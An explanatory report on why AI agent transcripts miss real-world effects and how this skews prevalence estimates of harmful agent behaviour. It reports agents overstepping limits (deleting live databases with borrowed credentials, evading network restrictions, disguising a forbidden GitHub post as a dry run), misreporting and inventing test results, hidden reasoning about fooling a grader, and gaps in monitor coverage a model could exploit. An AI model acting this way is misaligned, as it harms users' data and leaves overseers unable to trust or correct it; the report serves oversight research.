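# What AI Agents Do That Their Transcripts Do Not Show, and How This Distorts Estimates of Harmful Behaviour

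## What does an AI agent's transcript record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as a shell (the text interface for running commands on a computer), a browser or a payment service. It can edit files, send emails or pay invoices itself, whereas a chatbot only writes replies and leaves any action to its user. An agent may take hundreds of these steps in one session.

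To find out what an agent did, people usually start with its transcript, the stored sequence of the model's inputs and outputs in one session, including its requests to use tools and the results returned to it. The files, databases, accounts and services that the agent changes are separate from the transcript, and their actual condition is the world state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction for testing agents. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome of the test depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

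### The agent loop

The model only produces text. It "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. A second program, the harness, runs the model in a loop, carries out its requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to show what enters the record at each step.

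The harness begins by assembling an input. In Codex, this includes general instructions, a description of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The transcript records all of this, but not the contents of the disk or the code behind the tools. The model receives only a tool's name, its purpose and the form of input it accepts, so it has to use the tool without seeing how it works.

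The model then produces an output, such as a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call contains an identifier, the name of the tool and the input, for instance a city for a weather lookup. The transcript includes the full call but may record the model's reasoning less completely. Bolin's example from Codex contains a short summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

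Next the harness executes the call. The action takes effect during this step, but nothing enters the transcript while it happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, describes a hypothetical agent that builds a software project containing a malicious component. The tool call is an ordinary build command, but while it runs, the component reads the user's login key and changes the shell's settings. The call shows neither act, and the result may not mention them either.

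When execution ends, the harness appends a tool result to the conversation. The result must include the identifier of the call it answers, but its content and the flag that marks an error are optional. Anthropic gives a result with no content as a valid example. The model receives the result and produces its next output, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call. In Codex, that last output is a message to the user, such as a note that the requested file now exists. Bolin remarks that the main product of such an agent is often the code on the user's machine, which the message only describes.

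Transcripts of long sessions leave out even more. Once a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, part of which is encrypted. Someone who has only the model's latest input therefore cannot see the early steps in their original form. Undoing an agent's work can also remove part of the record, since a rollback cuts back the session history too, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The paper therefore recommends that the harness keep its approvals and audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

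### Tool results can be partial, late or wrong

A tool result shows only what the tool's author chose to report and what the network delivered. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, interfered with their replies in a dozen ways, and kept a ledger of what had actually taken effect. A timeout in this sandbox can mean that the service never ran the request, that it ran the request but the reply was lost, or that it will run the request ninety seconds later. When a batch of database entries times out, half of them may have been written. The agent may also receive an ordinary success message when the network has delivered its request twice. Checking does not always help, because a search of the sent mail lags by two minutes and so misses any email sent within that time.

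Real services have the same ambiguity. Stripe's payment documentation, *Advanced error handling*, tells developers to treat a 500 server error as indeterminate, because the operation may have succeeded anyway.

The agent's own account has the same faults. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The reports are public complaints and security reports, so the figure cannot represent agents in general, but it does show that an agent's cheerful closing message is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

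In this report, a side effect is a change in the world state that the task did not call for. Programmers use the term more broadly, for any lasting change that an operation makes. Some side effects are trivial. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), which examines what agents do after a failed step, counts an action as harmful only if it causes a state change that the task statement does not allow. By this rule, buying the wrong product is harmful, but swapping the product in a shopping cart is not. The paper distinguishes between applying an effect twice, destroying something unrelated to the task, and making a new change that nobody required, and it labels each by comparing database snapshots.

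### A constructed example: one refund, paid twice

This example is invented, but each step follows the documented behaviour of real payment services. A customer has paid a shop $100 for two lamps, and one arrives broken. The shop tells its support agent to refund $40. The agent calls the refund tool, and the payment provider pays out refund A, but the reply is lost. After thirty seconds, the harness stops waiting and returns an error to the model. The agent sends the same request again, the provider pays out refund B, and this time the reply arrives. The agent tells the shop that the customer has received $40, although the two refunds total $80.

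The refund has to be partial for this to work. Stripe's *Create a refund* specifies an error for attempts to refund a charge that has already been fully refunded, but allows several partial refunds up to the original amount. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes a similar system for online shops, which automatically rejects duplicate full refunds and offers developers a safeguard for partial ones. The provider must also be unable to recognise the repeated request. Stripe lets the client label a request with an idempotency key, so that a retry with the same key does not start a second operation, but the tool in the example sends no key.

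Four records of the event now exist.

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Two identical calls for $40, one error (a timeout), one success with the number of refund B, a closing message about $40 | Refund A |
| Harness log | Two outgoing requests with their times, no reply to one of them, a reply to the other | Whether the provider acted on the unanswered request |
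| Provider's ledger | Refunds A and B, $40 each, against the same $100 charge | The shop's instruction to pay only one |
| Customer's account | Two credits of $40 | The reason for either, and any sign of an agent |

The transcript looks like competent work because it shows a fault, a retry and a success. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise uses a payment instruction sent twice to argue that a transcript usually cannot establish whether the request reached the payment service or whether the service acted on it. Jarmak recommends that the system record the sending of a request, its outside effect and the saving of its result as separate events. Such a record would not prove that refund A exists, but it would show that confirmation was missing. Jarmak concedes that the case for this approach rests on engineering argument, since nobody has compared such records with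 transcripts in a controlled study.

The ledger is also incomplete. Two partial refunds on one charge are ordinary, and they would have been correct if both lamps had arrived broken. Only the transcript contains the instruction and the retry that make refund B a mistake. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, customers see a refund roughly five to ten business days after the shop issues it, and a refund can still fail after that and return to the shop's balance. Someone who checked the customer's account on the day of the session would therefore see neither refund.

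A careful agent would check whether the first request had worked before retrying, and in this example the list of refunds would have shown refund A. The best current models mostly do check. In Li's experiment, the six strongest models, when instructed to do everything exactly once, duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the sessions in which the service had acted but its reply was lost. Checking doesn't prevent duplication when the timed-out request is still in progress, because the agent finds nothing and tries again, and then the original request also goes through. In these sessions, the same models duplicated the action 56% of the time, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Li caused all of these faults deliberately, so the percentages show what agents do once a fault occurs, but not how often such faults occur in ordinary use.

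Li also proves that better judgment cannot close this gap. Two hidden states of the world, *s* and *s′*, are observation-equivalent for a response *o* if *P(o | s) = P(o | s′)* and every check made before the effect becomes visible returns the same answer in both. Suppose that in *s* the request never ran, and that in *s′* it will run after a long delay. An agent that always completes its task must retry in *s*. Until the delayed request runs, *s′* looks the same, so the agent retries there too and causes a duplicate. It can avoid this only if the delay has a known limit or the request carries a key that makes repetition harmless. If the agent makes no further check, both states leave the same transcript, so even a skilled reader cannot tell them apart later.

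Some harnesses and software libraries automatically repeat a failed request without involving the model, so the transcript contains only one call and one success. When Li added automatic retries with no key attached, the share of sessions in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 sessions that produced a duplicate.

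### Absent, overlooked and unexamined evidence

Refund A is a case of absent evidence because the harm occurred but nothing in the transcript establishes it. One test for absent evidence is whether the transcript could have been identical, word for word, if the harm had not happened. The timeout may rightly make an experienced reader suspicious, but the transcript cannot confirm the harm. The same limit applies to automatic transcript scanners. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) leaves certain checks out of its scanners because they require comparing changes in components outside the transcript.

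Overlooked evidence is in the transcript, but the reader misses it. A command that deletes the wrong folder may appear among two hundred harmless ones, or the agent may describe it as routine. Language models can miss such evidence too. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) found in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* that a model judging transcripts sometimes passed a session as harmless even though the transcript included the harmful command. A better reader, or a second one, can catch what was missed, but neither would help with refund A, where the evidence is not in the transcript.

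Some transcripts are not kept, or are never read. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default keeps its transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days, and business customers can arrange for Anthropic to retain no data. Bolin mentions a similar arrangement at OpenAI. There are good privacy reasons for such rules. But if the lamp shop reconciles its accounts once a quarter, it may discover the missing $40 after the transcript has gone. It will then have no way to find out whether the agent, an employee or the payment software was to blame, even though the transcript might have shown this.

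The distinction matters most to prevalence studies, which estimate what share of sessions or actions contain a given behaviour. When these studies use transcripts, researchers collect them, have people or a language model label each one for the behaviour, and report the share labelled as containing it.

Overlooked evidence lowers a study's recall, the share of truly harmful cases it catches. Researchers can measure this loss by having more careful readers go over a sample again. Absent evidence also lowers recall, but a second reading will not reveal that loss because the second reader has the same transcript as the first. Two readers can agree on every session and both count the double refund as harmless. Unexamined sessions drop out of both the total and the count of harmful cases, so the reported rate may be too low, too high or about right, depending on how those sessions differ from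 the examined ones.

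## How do researchers estimate the rate of harmful agent behaviour from transcripts?

A prevalence study divides the number of harmful cases researchers found by the number of cases they searched. To find harmful cases, researchers choose which traffic to study, draw a sample, run an automated classifier over it, and review what the classifier flags. The resulting rate depends heavily on what they leave out during these steps and what they count in the denominator.

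### From traffic to a percentage

Researchers seldom have access to all the traffic they want to study. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured twenty kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT, using only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats and all traffic from OpenAI employees, enterprise customers, Codex and the API (the interface through which customers' own software calls a model). They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They describe their rates as "most representative of this filtered slice of production traffic".

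Academics have to work with transcripts that users make available. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 20,574 coding-agent sessions that developers had put in public code repositories or agreed to share. They note that the sample favours early adopters and leaves out private projects and work inside companies.

The next step is the sample. If it is uniformly random, the share of bad cases in the sample estimates the share in the traffic, but rare behaviour then requires a very large sample. Williams and colleagues took about 700,000 conversations with the model GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026, and calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to notice it. They assumed that their audit catches any kind that turns up at least ten times. If its true rate is *θ*, the number of cases in *N* conversations follows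 a binomial distribution, and the threshold is the smallest *θ* for which

*P*(Binomial(*N*, *θ*) < 10) ≤ 0.005.

The figure of 0.005 comes from splitting a 5% risk of missing any new kind of behaviour across up to ten kinds. For 700,000 conversations, the threshold is about 0.0029%, or one in 35,000. The study can miss rarer behaviour by chance alone. To use their example, a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

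A classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, then labels the sampled items. Its verdict depends on how much of the record it receives. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company's staff used widely before release, describes two monitors that process stored traffic from most staff. Both are built on the older model Claude Opus 4.6. One receives only completions. A completion is a single output of the model, so an agent produces a new one on each pass through the loop. This monitor covers every completion with written reasoning from the most common harnesses, and 5% of those from elsewhere that show signs of tool use. The other monitor also receives the prompt, which contains the earlier conversation and the tool results. It covers a quarter of the completions in which agents from the common harnesses take an action, everything the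 first monitor flags, and a small sample of the rest.

Tang and colleagues had to shorten their material, so they cut long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end, but left the developers' messages whole. When they repeated the extraction on 30 uncut sessions, the findings overlapped by 82% with those from the shortened versions.

Classifiers raise false alarms, so flagged cases need checking. Tang and colleagues' first pass produced 29,896 episodes of apparent trouble, and a second pass by the same model kept 16,118 of them. Two experts read 200 of those and judged 93% genuine. At Anthropic, the completion-only monitor flags 1.2% of monitored internal traffic. Other software then removes the usual false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 agent runs a week. The rates Anthropic published are below 0.01%. If those rates and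 the 1.2% both count completions, the figure for any one behaviour must exclude more than 99% of the initial flags.

Reading flagged cases exposes false alarms, but finding the cases that the classifier missed requires reading unflagged material. The best design among these studies is from a study of chat rather than agents. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a language model labelled 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for talk of suicide or self-injury. Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the model had labelled them. If such readers find no missed cases among *n* conversations, a rule of thumb, the rule of three, gives 95% confidence that missed cases make up less than 3/*n* of the total, or 0.5% for 600 conversations. This would be of little use for very rare behaviour. To show that missed cases make up less than 0.01% of completions,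 researchers would need to read 30,000 completions and find no missed cases.

Anthropic instead tested its completion-only monitor on known bad text, which a model had written while playing a misaligned character. The monitor flagged 72% of these completions.

Researchers then divide the number of cases that survive review, *K*, by the number of sampled items, *N*. When *K* is zero, the estimated rate is also zero, which is hard to believe for any behaviour worth looking for. In their forecasts and comparisons, Williams and colleagues therefore use (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), so a behaviour that never appears in 700,000 conversations gets a rate of about 0.00007%. If some traffic is sampled at a lower rate, each case from it has to count for more, so a case from a 25% sample counts as four.

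### What the published rates count

The lowest figures are in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model. Attempts to get round a restriction in order to finish the user's task appeared in less than 0.01% of completions "on the internal monitored distribution", as did starting further agents with looser permissions than the user probably wanted. Unauthorised data transfer appeared in less than 0.0002%. In these cases, the model put confidential information meant for a colleague on a web page that outsiders could also open. Clearly dishonest behaviour also appeared in less than 0.0002%. Most of this came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic gives only upper limits, without the counts behind them.

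Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies agents run by the company's customers. Claude labelled 0.8% of a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on the public API as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure estimates how often agents take actions that could not be undone if they were wrong. It does not measure how often they cause harm, since most emails to customers are presumably sent because somebody asked for them.

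Williams and colleagues found that 259 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies claimed to have finished a task or answered a question without having done so. They also found that 207 per 100,000 misstated what a tool returned or invented a result. The first rate, about a quarter of one percent, is not directly comparable to Anthropic's hundredth of a percent, because one counts false claims to chat users and the other counts attempts to escape restrictions, and the two companies divided by different units.

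| Study | Whose traffic | Unit underneath | What the classifier received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Most of Anthropic's staff | Completions | Output and reasoning, and for part of the traffic also the prompt |
| Anthropic, agent autonomy | API customers | Tool calls | The call, the standing instructions and the conversation so far |
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT users who share their data | Replies, with only the last one in each sample labelled | The conversation, with the model's full reasoning for misaligned behaviour |
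| Tang and colleagues | Developers who publish or share their logs | Developers' messages, or episodes | The logged session, with long agent turns shortened |

None of the four methods includes inspecting the systems that the agents acted on. For the web pages in the system card, the transcript ends with the page online, and the web server's access log would be needed to check whether an outsider ever opened it. In the API study, Anthropic acknowledges that it has "no way to determine whether the financial trades Claude orders are actually executed", and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. Its staff also could not read the underlying calls, for privacy reasons.

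Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer objects to what the agent did, so they miss cases such as an agent deleting a file without anyone noticing. Their second pass also discarded 13,778 records. In 36% of these, the first pass had flagged the agent for not doing something that it might have done outside the log. Discarding these records was sensible if the aim was a clean set of examples, but it also removed about 4,900 possible failures from the count because the transcripts didn't show whether the agent had failed.

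OpenAI came closest to having the missing evidence. For a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, chosen from sessions where they had the complete state of the code. They used the code to imitate tool results for a newer model, so convincingly that another model picked the imitation as the real session 49.5% of the time. The experiment did not involve checking what the original agents had done to the code.

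Anthropic also acknowledges that its internal monitoring misses some agent use, and that a model could in principle predict which use is missed. It thinks models are unlikely to exploit this and compares the gap to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall". That comparison seems fair if agents behave similarly in monitored and unmonitored use. The published percentages cover only monitored use, so readers cannot use them to check this.

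### Completions, sessions and users

The same events can give very different rates depending on whether researchers divide by episodes, sessions or repositories. Tang and colleagues found eleven episodes in which an agent did damage that was hard to reverse, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Those eleven make up 0.07% of episodes, at most 0.05% of sessions and, if no repository was damaged twice, 0.7% of the 1,639 repositories. A developer deciding whether to let an agent into a project would probably care most about the repository figure.

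The gap widens when the unit is a single completion. Suppose that every session has *m* completions and that a share *p* of all completions is bad. The share of sessions with at least one bad completion, *s*, must then lie in the range

*p* ≤ *s* ≤ *mp*.

For a given share of bad completions, *p*, the share of sessions with at least one bad completion, *s*, is lowest if bad completions fill whole sessions and highest if each one falls in a different session. If they are scattered at random and each session has *m* completions, *s* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

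For a realistic *m*, Tang and colleagues cite an earlier collection of 6,000 coding sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. The table below treats each call as one completion and Anthropic's upper limits as the actual rates. Its last column is for someone who has run 750 sessions, as some Claude Code users in Anthropic's autonomy study had.

| Share of completions | Share of sessions | Chance that a user with 750 sessions has met it |
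|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.59% | 99% |
| 0.0002% | 0.012% | 8.5% |

These illustrations probably overstate the shares of sessions and users affected, because bad completions tend to cluster. An agent that runs into a restriction may try several ways round it in one session. Still, nearly every heavy user could have encountered a behaviour whose rate per completion sounds negligible.

Units can also change within one document. The Claude Mythos Preview system card puts clear cover-ups at less than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, but it gives the upper limit for unauthorised data transfers as two in a million completions. At 59 completions per transcript, that is 118 transfers per million transcripts. If each affected transcript contains one transfer, the limit for cover-ups is over a hundred times lower, although the published figures differ only by a factor of two.

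The overall rate also depends on how much uneventful work the denominator includes. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions mostly when it lacked access it needed, or when an outage or a bug blocked the task. If blocked agents produced 1% of completions and made all the attempts, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of blocked agents' completions contained an attempt. If the company fixed its permissions, or if staff gave the model more easy tasks, the overall rate would fall even if the model behaved the same way when blocked.

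For similar reasons, comparisons over time are unreliable. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models, although updates to the system's instructions in that period may explain part of this. Upper limits are even less informative about trends. Anthropic's later card covering Mythos 5.1 again reports a group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The true rate could have risen or fallen tenfold between the two models, and both statements would still be correct.

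### Why researchers use transcripts anyway

Transcripts are already in one place. Anthropic could study tool calls from thousands of customers without logging in to their databases, which each customer would have had to agree to. A classifier can also process a million items, while Anthropic's researchers read about 50 agent runs a week. When a new concern comes up, researchers can search stored transcripts again, as Anthropic did in its later reviews of past incidents.

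The method has also found behaviour that testing missed. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic tested an early version for 24 hours and found no reason to withhold it from them. It found the most concerning behaviour only later, while monitoring internal use. Anthropic says this was partly because very long sessions are hard to simulate in a test, and partly because catching rare behaviour takes many transcripts.

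Transcripts record attempts better than the world state does. During training, Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly four in five attempts may have left no trace outside the transcript. The system card also describes an earlier version of the model that was told to take only read-only actions but needed information it could get only by posting a comment on the code-hosting site GitHub. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment and then printed a note claiming that this was a dry run. The command was denied permission to run, and the model called it an accident. Because the comment was never posted, an inspection of GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

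When researchers have the model's written reasoning, it can help them tell a mistake from a deception. Williams and colleagues, for example, use the category "fabricated facts" for replies that present information as true after the model has indicated in its reasoning that it is not. They also tested how much access to the reasoning helps a grader predict rates of misaligned behaviour from a public collection of chats. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.5 on average with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

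However, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its intent. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic's researchers found from Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was working out how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning did not mention this. In one case, the hidden reasoning was about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

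## By which routes does harm escape the transcript?

Harm can escape a transcript by at least five routes. A command may do more than its text shows, or an action may be harmful only because of a fact the agent never looked up. The effect may come after the session ends, or it may occur in another system or through another person or agent. The agent may also misreport what it did. A single incident can involve several of these routes.

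Even a reader who noticed everything in the transcript and knew all the public documentation would miss some of this harm if they could not inspect the systems the agent acted on.

### A command does more than its text shows

A short command can start a long program whose instructions are not in the transcript, as in the malicious build described earlier. That build was hypothetical, but Zhong and colleagues also tested working agents on 11 small projects they had prepared. In each project, a routine command, such as running a formatter or clearing out old build files, also deleted or overwrote files unrelated to the task. The destructive lines were in a readable script in some projects, several scripts deep in others, and in a compiled program without source code in three. Claude Code ran the command in ten of the 11 projects, causing the damage. In the other, it decompiled the program and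 asked the user before going on. Codex asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, but the request showed only the command, so the user would have known no more than the agent about what it would do.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder with a planted file. The file had the same name as a standard component of the programming language Python. Python could load it instead of the real one, run its extra code and then continue normally, so the task still succeeded. The extra code only wrote a harmless marker file, and a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change. The planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. It ran most often, in 39 of 45 trials, when other software usually loads the component in the background. In those 45 trials, agents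 wrote an instruction to load it themselves only eight times.

A perfect reader could have worked out much of this. In 80 of the 90 trials, the agent displayed the planted file before it first ran, so the reader could infer from the file's contents and the list of commands that Python would load it. In 59 of those 80 trials, the agent had the same information and the code ran anyway. But if the agent never opens the file, or if the program is compiled, the reader has only the command, and the transcript may contain no evidence of the harm. Occasionally even the command is missing. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code deleted all of a user's own files from the home directory, and the logs did not contain the exact command.

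### The agent never looked up a crucial fact

Sometimes the command does what its text says, and the harm depends on the circumstances. In another report in the same collection, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, copied a set of legal documents and then deleted the originals, which is an ordinary way to move files. But the originals were empty placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty too, and the user lost 110 documents.

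A larger accident occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials did not match. The agent searched unrelated files and found an access token with much broader permissions. It then deleted the live database and its attached backups with a single call to the hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later said it had recovered the data, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

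In a written explanation that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent said it had not read Railway's documentation on how storage volumes work across environments: "I guessed instead of verifying". A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but a transcript can at least show whether it opened the documentation.

A perfect reader of the transcript can supply general knowledge but not facts about the particular system the agent was working on. At PocketOS, the reader would have recognised that a deletion with a borrowed token was dangerous, but whether the volume contained live customer data depended on how the company had set up its storage. With the legal documents, the reader can detect the harm only if the agent happened to list the file sizes, because the transcript then includes the sizes of zero. Otherwise it shows a successful copy followed by a deletion that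 looks routine.

### The effect comes after the session ends

An agent can leave behind something that has effects later, such as a script, a scheduled job or a note in its own memory. In one case from the collection, Claude changed a user's audio-generation script to delete files automatically, and the user lost 50 voice samples that had taken seven sessions to select. The samples were deleted when the script ran, which may happen in a later session than the edit.

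Some agents have no fixed stopping point. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, chat and a computer. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. It can also run scheduled jobs in separate sessions, so the transcript in which an agent sets up a job may not show anything the job does. Many scheduled jobs failed to start during the study, so it would also have been wrong to assume that every job ran.

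Memory creates a similar gap. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) points out that each task may change the stored files that later tasks start from. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 20 test tasks in which sensitive data ends up in an agent's memory. In a later conversation, a request such as "remind me what we found while debugging" can lead the agent to reveal that data. The first transcript then contains the secret, but the disclosure appears only in the second, as the reply to an ordinary question.

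Harm can also build up gradually. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) summarises an incident from the study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents kept storing large email attachments and memory files, each action acceptable on its own, until the mail server stopped working.

In the audio script case, a perfect reader could have predicted the deletion from the edit, but could not have known whether the script ever ran or whether the user had a backup. To predict the mail server's failure, the reader would have needed to know how much space was left. A prevalence study that labels actions one at a time might label none of them harmful, even though the server failed.

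### The effect occurs elsewhere

When an agent acts on someone else's system, the tool result usually confirms that the system accepted the request, but it doesn't show what happens to the people who depend on that system. In another of the 290 reports, Claude Code rewrote the history of another contributor's branch and forced the new version onto the shared online copy. A perfect reader would find the command and know that it replaces the old history, but not whether the contributor had a copy of the old version or had built further work on it.

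Leaked secrets can also cause harm that the transcript does not show. The transcript may show an agent sending a password to an outside address, but any misuse happens on other people's computers, perhaps months later.

Other agents can add to the consequences of what an agent does. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash disabled its own email program to protect a secret that a stranger had told it. The next day, at its owner's request, Ash published a post about what had happened on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. Shapira and colleagues learned of this only from acquaintances outside the laboratory. The harm was slight, but nobody could have found it by reading Ash's transcript up to the post, because it depended entirely on what another agent did afterwards.

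When several agents work in one place, it is harder to tell which one caused harm. A Cursor user in the collection found that project files were disappearing while five agents were running, and could not tell which was responsible. A reader who missed nothing in the five transcripts would be able to identify the agent if the files were deleted by explicit commands, but might not if they were deleted from inside a script.

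### The agent's report is false

People who delegate work often read only the agent's closing report. A perfect reader of the whole transcript can catch a false report only if the rest of the transcript contains evidence against it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports from real coding sessions with the preceding conversations and tool results. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had shown an older version of the software, so a careful reader could have caught the error. The study's automated detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims that the annotators had identified.

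These figures cover only claims whose truth the researchers could determine from the records. The researchers also collected 395 claims that the agent corrected or admitted were false after a user challenged them. For 56 of these (14%), the records did not show the relevant state of the work, so the researchers could not tell exactly how the claim was wrong.

False reports are also common in tests with known outcomes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had not finished a requested review claimed to have completed it in 52.8% of cases, and in another 27.5% they did not disclose that it was unfinished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps whose databases show whether a task succeeded. Agents that explicitly signal completion falsely signalled success in 75.8% of their failures,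 and model judges could barely tell these failures from real successes.

A report that omits a problem can mislead as much as one that makes a false claim. In the experiment with the planted Python file, 49 of the 62 final reports from trials where the code ran did not mention the problem. Three reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which the outside monitor logged 19 runs. Yang, Lu and colleagues also found that the folder could mislead, because the marker file had been deleted or overwritten by the end of ten trials.

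### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform. Tom's Hardware, which follows his account, reports that on the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent admitted the deletion and called it a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

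Lemkin then asked about recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and said it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback, and it worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

| What the agent said | What the database or documentation showed |
|---|---|
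| It had deleted the live database | The data was gone, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| Replit could not roll back a database | Rollback covers database changes |
| It had destroyed all versions | The rollback restored the data |

According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The public accounts don't show which. They also differ on the invented user data he found. SFist describes it as part of a cover-up after the deletion, but Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin complained about fake data before the day he discovered the loss, so the agent may have been inventing data for other reasons.

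A perfect reader would probably have found the deletion, since the agent carried it out and then admitted it. The same reader, knowing Replit's documentation, would have doubted the agent's claim that rollback would not work, but only trying a rollback could show whether the data was still there. A less informed reader would have concluded that the company had lost its data permanently. The false report made the harm look greater than it was, so errors in agents' reports do not always lower estimates of harm.

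### What 290 public reports contain

The broadest evidence on what agents and users notice comes from 290 reports of file misuse collected by Zhong and colleagues, who also built a filesystem called YoloFS to prevent such accidents. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Of the 290, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's software vulnerability database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

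The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated impact. They first analysed 100 reports by hand and defined categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels against their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions.

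The table gives their findings for the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports in which the answer was unknown, and one row adds up to more than 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files wrongly 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
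| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, misreported what had happened 11% |
| Did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with much effort 29%, partly 17%, not at all 23% |

The misreporting included claiming to have fixed every bug when the agent had fixed none, generating fake test results and making up recovery steps. The 68% is more worrying for anyone who relies on transcripts, because when an agent carries on normally, its transcript contains no apology or alarm to search for.

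Of the 290 reports, the researchers found that the model was a cause in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Many reports had more than one of these causes. In 52 reports, the harness had a filter that judged commands by their text and so missed their effects. In another 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. The first of the five routes therefore hides harm from live safeguards as well as from later readers. The researchers did not sort their reports by route, so the collection does not show which is most common.

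### Why these shares are not rates

The 290 reports cannot show how often agents misuse files, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The percentages also do not describe harmful sessions in general, because people choose what to report. If an agent deletes a file, notices and restores it, the user has little reason to post about it, so the collection probably overrepresents permanent losses relative to quick recoveries. The number of reports about each product also depends on where its users complain, so Claude Code's 97 reports against Copilot's 28 do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous.

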